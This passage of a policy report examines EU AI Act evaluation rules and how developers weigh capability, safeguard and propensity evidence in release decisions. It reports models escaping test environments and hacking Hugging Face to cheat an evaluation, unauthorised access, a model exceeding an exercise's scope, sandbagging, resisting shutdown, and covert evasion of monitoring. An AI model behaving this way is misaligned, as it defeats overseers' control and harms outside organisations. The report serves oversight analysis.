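The 10-point increase comes from capability evidence, perhaps including an uplift study, and the 95 percent figure comes from safeguard tests. Neither source provides the number of attackers, which is probably the least certain of the three figures.

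### Tiers and the safety margin

The provider decides whether a risk is acceptable using systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk it defines in advance. Under Measure 4.1, tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and may also include propensities, risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier its models have already reached.

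The hospital developer might define its first tier as breaking into a fifth of small, unmonitored networks, and its second as doing the same to larger networks with security staff. Its model has scored above the first threshold, which doesn't automatically prevent a release, but the Framework has to describe the safeguards needed at that tier. The capability result determines how strong the safeguards should be, and the safeguard tests show whether they are strong enough.

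Letting providers define their tiers without propensities is a weakness for loss of control. Suppose two models are equally capable, but one resists being shut down in a fifth of realistic tests and the other never does. A provider that defines its tiers only by capability would put both in the same tier. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring providers to consider everything they learned in their analysis, including any propensity results, when they make the final decision, but it doesn't specify how much weight those results should have.

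Basing tiers on capability avoids the main weakness of a trigger based on behaviour, which is that a provider could escape it by training its model to pass the test.

The provider must also add a safety margin. It covers improvements in capability after the assessment, errors such as poor elicitation, and the possibility that people will get around the safeguards. These errors can multiply. In the hospital example, suppose better elicitation would have shown that the model adds 20 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and that the safeguards really stop only 85 percent of attacks. The expected number of additional attacks each year would be:

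| Increase in each attacker's chance of success | Safeguards stop 95% | Safeguards stop 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 3 |
| 20 points | 2 | 6 |

If the developer's limit were four additional attacks a year, either error alone would leave the risk within the limit, but both together would not. A developer that checked each error separately could easily miss this.

The Code lets providers define their own risk tiers and acceptable levels of risk, which they must justify to the AI Office. Two providers could therefore reach different decisions about equally dangerous models while both following the Code. If a provider finds a risk unacceptable, it must take the necessary steps before proceeding, such as withholding or restricting the model and improving its safeguards, and then reassess the risk.

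### The Model Report

The provider gives its evidence to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

The report must explain why the provider considers the risks acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. It must also describe how testers scored the model and elicited its capabilities, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Random selection makes it harder for a provider to show only its best examples, although five samples are too few to reveal rare failures.

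Measure 7.3 also requires a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk "with the model fully elicited". The hospital developer would compare one additional attack a year with safeguards to 20 without. For another model, the comparison might be one attack with safeguards to two without. The remaining risk is the same, but a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards would be far more serious for the first model. A report that gave only the remaining risk would not show this difference.

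The provider must also describe the limitations of its safeguards. The Code's example is that training on undesirable behaviour can make such behaviour harder to detect later. Kutasov and colleagues found this problem with blackmail scenarios.

A report can go out of date if the model gets more training, new tools or more computing time, or if better tests become available. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the case for releasing it, the provider must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version. Providers must also monitor the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects after release. The public may see little of this evidence, because the Code requires providers to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

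### How much testing the AI Office can require

EU law limits how much work a regulator can demand for a given benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, applies this principle to tests of AI models. Staff of the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre co-wrote it in a personal capacity. A Commission notice, *New paper in Science* (Knowledge4Policy, 2026), states that the paper does not commit the AI Office.

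Under the principle of proportionality, a required evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues consider an evaluation suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. The evaluation should be realistic, rigorous, specific to the risk and sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance. A hacking test on which every new model scores 100 percent is no longer sensitive, even if it is realistic.

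An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less of a burden. Suppose tests A and B are equally informative, but A costs €10,000 and B costs €30,000. The regulator shouldn't require B. Test C costs €60,000 and is much more informative than either, so it could still be necessary. Balancing means deciding whether C's extra information is worth €50,000 more than A, which depends partly on how dangerous the model seems and how large the provider is. The burden includes intrusion as well as money, such as giving testers access to sensitive parts of the model.

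The paper illustrates this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

- HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model strong hints, including the code that contains the flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but a success is only a weak sign of danger.
- BountyBench is closer to the work of real security experts and includes a wider range of tasks. It takes more effort to set up and more computing power to run.
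- CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws, so its results are statistically stronger. It also appears to be the most expensive.

A regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if the model does well or there are other signs of high risk. Mougan and colleagues conclude that all three methods include evaluations that count as necessary, because each offers a level of information that the others can't provide more cheaply. They give no figures for information or cost, so their conclusion is a plausible judgement rather than a measured result. They acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to compare evaluations.

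Starting with a test that needs few resources makes sense for capabilities, as long as the model isn't deliberately failing. It works less well for propensities, because a model that behaves well in a mild scenario of this kind may still misbehave under more pressure. A good result is therefore not a strong reason to stop testing. Testers could instead begin with the scenario most likely to prompt misbehaviour, but the model might be more likely to recognise it as a test.

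The paper also considers the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to ignore a serious risk. It argues that this principle weighs considerably in favor of continuing to test until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. A provider therefore couldn't object to a more expensive test just because the cheaper one was inconclusive.

### Independent evaluators

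Because providers have a financial interest in releasing the models they test, the Code also requires independent external evaluators to test for each systemic risk. A provider is exempt if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", or if it searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the provider must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

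After release, the provider must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, that version's written reasoning if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators can test both versions to check the provider's comparison of the risk with and without safeguards.

The Code also protects the evaluators' work. A provider can't train its model on their test inputs or the model's answers without permission, which helps keep the tests useful. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

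The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. This definition is hard to apply in a small field where an evaluator's main customers may be the companies whose models need testing. The AI Office is developing a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an event report from 21 October 2026. In July, the Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations, who were generally positive but raised some concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence.

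The European AI Office has also invited applications for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The term presumably refers to outside evaluators working within a provider's organisation. That could give them better access to unreleased models and staff, but would make their independence harder to protect.

### The AI Office's own evaluations

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can do so to check compliance if the provider's documents and answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

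Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of 20 July 2026, evaluators' access can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and can match or exceed the access of the provider's own employees. Evaluators could therefore remove a model's safeguards to test its capabilities, then test the complete service as customers use it.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluation, because the provider might otherwise learn what the tests contain and train the model to pass them. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

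### The first information requests

A request for documents is a milder measure than an evaluation. The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and for any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. In its requests of 24 August 2026, it asked how much access external evaluators get, what developers do with safety advice from outsiders, how they monitor their models after release, and how they protect those models from theft, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some providers of advanced models did not receive these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

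The requests followed security incidents over the summer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent requests to both companies after it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

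Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market. But Article 55 explicitly covers systemic risks from a model's development, and the exclusion would be a weak defence for a model that was already on the market when the incident happened.

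### Staff and fines

According to Stan, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in late July 2026. A year earlier, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

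With 36 people, the unit could not routinely repeat providers' tests. Suppose ten providers each release three models a year, and three people spend 20 business days testing each model for each of the four specified risks. That would take 7,200 person-days, or about 33 people working full time for a year. The unit will have to choose a few models to test in depth and depend on Model Reports and external evaluators for the rest.

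For a company with a worldwide annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine of 3 percent would be €300 million. The Commission can also fine providers for withholding information or access. Otherwise, a company could avoid a damaging test result by refusing the test. According to Euractiv, if a company failed to answer the August requests, the Commission would send a second request and could fine the company if it still didn't reply.

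## How developers combine the two kinds of evidence in release decisions

The AI Office will mostly depend on the case that each developer makes for its own model. For any particular harm, a developer can argue for release in three ways:

- The inability argument is that the model can't cause the harm or give anyone much help in causing it. The evidence comes from capability tests.
- The safeguard argument is that the model could cause or assist the harm, but refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring will prevent it. The evidence comes from attempts to break those protections.
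- The propensity argument is that the model could cause the harm but doesn't tend to. The evidence comes from propensity tests and, after release, from records of how the model has behaved.

Most releases rely on both kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) states that, without safeguards, misuse of Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity could cause serious damage. Anthropic therefore sent queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

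### What defeats each argument

The inability argument fails if the model genuinely succeeds even once. It can also fail if the model gets better tools or fine-tuning after testing, or if there is evidence that the model failed the tests on purpose.

The safeguard argument fails if someone finds a reliable jailbreak or steals the weights. A developer can also make its own evidence obsolete by changing the safeguards after testing them. Two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic wanted to block fewer harmless requests, and it still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change may have reduced safety very little, but tests of the June filters no longer covered the product on sale.

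SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a way to catch such changes. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly sends models the same 542 biology prompts. Their topics range from those it thinks developers should restrict to those it thinks everyone should be able to ask about. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' results were stable, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the benign prompts to about 57 percent.

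The propensity argument applies only to harm that the model would start itself. If a criminal asks for help, safety depends on whether the model's safeguards keep it refusing. The propensity argument fails if the model misbehaves under realistic conditions, or if there is evidence that it behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, has shown such misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the model to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

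That is 21 percent of runs, and if the runs were independent, the true rate for this exercise could plausibly be from 11 to 35 percent. This rate is a poor estimate of how the model behaves for ordinary users, because they don't give it hacking challenges with the safeguards off. But Anthropic could no longer claim that the model reliably stays within the limits of a hacking task.

### Why inability becomes harder to argue

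The inability argument, which holds that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, weakens as models improve, partly because they can do more. For example, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks where testers can check the answer. So an argument that was sound for one model may be wrong for its successor a few months later.

The evidence from capability tests also gets weaker as models improve. A model that scores 10 percent on a test of the skills an attacker needs probably can't help an attacker much. If a later model scores 95 percent, the test no longer supports the claim that the model can't help with a real attack, though the claim may still be true. The developer then needs a harder test, and in biology the harder tests usually take scarce experts weeks of work.

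Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that when a model passes every test for a property, the developer should either presume the model has that property or find better tests. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did neither for Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that the tests were saturated and then relied largely on judgement. Judgement may well give the right answer, but outsiders can't easily check it.

A developer that can no longer argue inability has to rely on safeguards or propensity.

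### The companies' frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that sets capability thresholds in advance and ties safeguards to them, much as the Code does with its tiers. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, described here in its April 2025 version, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version. These are their thresholds for biological weapons:

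| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | CB-2: can stand in for the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Critical: enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
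| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | None |

All three lower thresholds concern people who aren't leading experts. They leave room for judgement, because words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" don't correspond to any particular test score.

Anthropic's protections for models it treats as having reached CB-1 include real-time filters, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, rapid-response plans, and security against theft of the weights, according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the developer's published document on a model's tests and safeguards). OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that has reached High, and also during development for Critical. Google DeepMind calls for security measures and a safety case (a structured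 argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), which the company reviews before an external launch.

The thresholds don't fully determine the safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, but still restricted access to its dual-use biology research capabilities because the model was so advanced in that field. This is a sensible precaution when nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies. It also fits Anthropic's February 2026 policy change. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card, the new version put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

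Anthropic also has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. One sign of crossing it is that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and potentially up to three times. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the pace has doubled. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects to that decision.

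### Where the findings appear

OpenAI's framework calls for a Capabilities Report and a separate Safeguards Report, and an internal advisory group reviews both. Google DeepMind compares a model's capabilities with its thresholds, then addresses the safeguards in the safety case. Anthropic presents both kinds of evidence in separate chapters of one system card.

The separation matters for Claude Opus 5.5 because an average of its results would be of little use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model equalled or beat Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. A different chapter covers tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers' requests pass through. In those tests, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Its behaviour had improved in long conversations about biological weapons but worsened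 in conversations about tracking and surveillance.

Outside evaluators may gather only one kind of evidence. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's online interface for ten business days, mainly to find out whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. METR warns in its summary that it doesn't assess whether the model has any particular alignment properties. Without that warning, a reader could mistake METR's testing for evidence that the model behaves well.

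A report can cover the two questions in separate chapters without giving them equal attention. Anthropic says that once it has the safeguards a threshold requires, it may spend less time discussing whether the model has crossed that threshold. This saves effort, but if the safeguards later fail, the amount of harm will depend on the capability that the company now measures less carefully.

### Known weapons and Claude Opus 5.5

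In September 2026, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so it used the safeguard argument for known weapons and the inability argument for new ones.

The system card bases both judgements largely on a comparison. Across Anthropic's biology tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and it had not overcome several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The results for Mythos 5.1 are therefore the best guide to the decision. On the automated tests for known weapons, Anthropic reported these scores:

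| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Level Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 1 | 0.81 | Above 0.80 |
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 2 | 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens |

The model passed three of the four marks and scored 2.6 times the experts' average on the virology questions. Anthropic concluded that the model "may" have crossed CB-1 and treated it as though it had. This is the right way to err, because wrongly ruling out the capability could contribute to a catastrophe, which is worse than spending money and annoying honest users unnecessarily.

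Small differences in these scores mean very little. When Anthropic updated the software for the virology questions, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking. A more serious problem is that the DNA test's automatic scoring may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

For tests that the model was likely to refuse, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use tasks. Anthropic thinks this made no important difference, which is probably right for CB-1 because the scores were high anyway. Underestimating the model's ability would matter more for CB-2, where the case for release depends on the model's limited ability.

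### New weapons and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's evidence on CB-2 comes largely from exercises with people. Experts in biology and chemistry worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Nobody has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

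Evidence from another exercise was more worrying, because generalists made up for most of their lack of expertise with the model's help. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from them, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

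CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, so this result seems to count against Anthropic's conclusion, but only weakly. The specialists weren't necessarily world-leading, and a defensive plan on paper is very different from a working weapon. Five teams are also too few to show much. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, that would have been weak evidence, because it would happen one time in ten if ability made no difference.

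Anthropic's case for staying below CB-2 depends more on the model's mistakes. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and dose figures that proved to be guesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, and its answers tended to dismiss practical obstacles until a user challenged them. Users who knew enough to do so caught more of the errors. These findings are good evidence that using the model well still requires an expert, but weaker evidence about what a well-funded team could do with it, since such a team might have several experts, though none world-leading.

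The wording of the threshold also affects whether a result counts as crossing it. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold from significantly helping people who want to develop new weapons to substituting for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new version strictly harder to cross and a weakening of the policy. An expert rating of "saves expert meaningful time" would make it hard to argue that a model is below the old threshold, but it is easily consistent with being below the new one.

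### The November judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the model's system card. Teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Most participants, 13 of 16 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario, said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

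By that measure, the newer model's help was worth nearly 80 percent more, but no team has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Graders and participants estimated the time savings, and there was no comparison group working without the model. As the trial with laboratory novices showed, good results on paper may not carry over to laboratory work.

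Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but reasonably asks what result would have changed it. Anthropic set a numerical threshold for the automated virology tasks, whereas the exercises for new weapons end in an overall judgement. Without a threshold, each new model can look like a modest improvement on the last. If five successive models were each 10 percent better than the one before, the fifth would be 61 percent better than the starting point, though no single step had looked alarming. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's methods would catch a sudden jump in advance, but thinks this model is unlikely to be one.

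A simple remedy would be for Anthropic to decide before the next exercise what combination of results would count as crossing CB-2. For instance, the criteria could be a minimum feasibility score and generalist teams matching recognised world leaders. These criteria would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could at least check whether the company had kept to them.

### METR's review of the case on misalignment

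Biological misuse starts with a person. For harm that starts with the model, Anthropic combines all three arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, sets out the case as a series of claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to pursue a harmful aim while hiding it from the people watching. This is an inability argument.
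- Known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is unlikely to exist across a wide range of situations. This is a propensity argument.
- Monitoring, sandboxes and other measures are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from most kinds of misalignment. This is a safeguard argument.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of Anthropic's case for that conclusion. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. METR put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims.

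The reviewers called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief, and METR based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says nothing was removed and no conclusions changed. METR's criticism of the monitoring would be hard for outsiders to check because it depends partly on examples they can't see.

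METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with much of the support for it, and that difference becomes important as models improve. A rough way to see why is to multiply three probabilities: that a model is able to do serious harm covertly, that it would be inclined to if able, and that the safeguards would then fail. With invented numbers, this might be

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001.

If a later model has a 60 percent chance of being able to do it, the result is

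0.60 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.03,

which is 30 times higher, although nobody has weakened the safeguards or changed the training. To get back to 0.001, the developer would have to cut the product of the other two probabilities from 0.05 to less than 0.002. It would also need evidence good enough to show that it had done so, and this is what METR found lacking. The real situation may be worse than the calculation, because an ability to act covertly would also help a model get past monitoring.

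In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported somewhat stronger covert capabilities than in its previous models, but said this didn't raise the risk above the level in its August assessment. That may be true, but each such increase reduces the margin of a safety case that rests mainly on the model's lack of capability.

### One model released in two ways

The inability argument also becomes more important when a developer publishes a model's weights. Suppose a developer first offers a model as a monitored online service and later makes the same model available for anyone to download. The second column below gives the test results, and the other two show what each is worth after release:

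| Evidence | Result | As a monitored service | With public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology planning test | 0.85 | Still applies | Still applies, but users can fine-tune the model to do better |
| Refusals of plainly harmful requests | 99.5% | Applies until someone finds a jailbreak | Applies only if users leave the refusals in place |
| Red team's time to get past all safeguards | 300 hours | Applies while the safeguards stay the same | No longer applies |
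| Time to detect and close a suspicious account | 2 days | Applies if monitoring works as it did in the test | No longer applies, since there are no accounts |
| Misbehaviour in realistic agent tasks | 0.1% | Applies to similar set-ups | Applies only to unmodified copies in similar set-ups |

The capability score is the same whether the developer offers the model as a service or releases its weights publicly, but most of the safeguard evidence applies only to the service. For the service, the developer can admit that the model might help someone acquire a pathogen and argue that the safeguards make that help too difficult to get. If the developer releases the weights, it has to argue that the model can't provide that help, which is very hard to do with a score of 0.85.

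Monitoring can matter even when users have expertise. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Anthropic could not have blocked them if they had been running a downloaded model.

Evidence about one version of a service may also not apply to another. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Tests of Fable's filters are therefore no evidence that Mythos is safe. For Mythos, Anthropic relies much more on checking who the customers are and how they use the model, and it can withdraw access if it makes a mistake.

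A developer that publishes weights can't do that, so it makes sense to set a lower capability limit for public weights than for a service, and to test the model against that limit before publishing.

### Putting both kinds of evidence into one number

Some organisations combine capability and safety results to make models easier to compare. Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, uses benchmarks to give each model a capability score and a safety score, and combines them in a risk index. An index of this type should rise with capability and fall with safety. For illustration, the simplest formula that does this is

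risk = C × (1 − S),

where C is the capability score and S is the safety score, both from 0 to 1. The formula makes intuitive sense, because a model that can do nothing dangerous gets a risk of zero, as does one that never gives an unsafe answer. But very different models can get the same result:

| Model | Capability (C) | Safety (S) | Risk as a service | Risk if users remove the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
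| Weak model with leaky safeguards | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Stronger successor | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Very strong model with good safeguards | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

If these were three generations from the same developer, the index would stay flat even though the models had become three times as capable and much more dependent on their safeguards. The index also would not show what the developer should do next, since the weak model needs better refusals and the very strong one needs protection against theft.

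The formula also treats the scores as more exact than they are. Going from 0.3 to 0.6 on a biology quiz doesn't necessarily double the harm a model could help someone do. A safety score based on plainly worded requests may not predict how the model responds to a jailbreak. A more complicated formula could weight the two scores differently, but someone would have to choose the weights, and no weighting would fix a safety score that no longer applies.

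A combined index is useful for picking out which of dozens of models need a closer look. For a release decision, the developer needs the capability and safety scores separately, along with the test conditions for each.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports the two kinds of result separately. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek covered performance and security in different sections. DeepSeek's models were generally less capable than the best US models. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US reference models.

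In a single index, DeepSeek's lower capability might have partly offset its weaker safeguards. With separate results, a company choosing a model for customer service can look mainly at security, while an official worried about cyberattacks can start with capability. Both can also see what would change if DeepSeek's next model were much more capable but no better protected.
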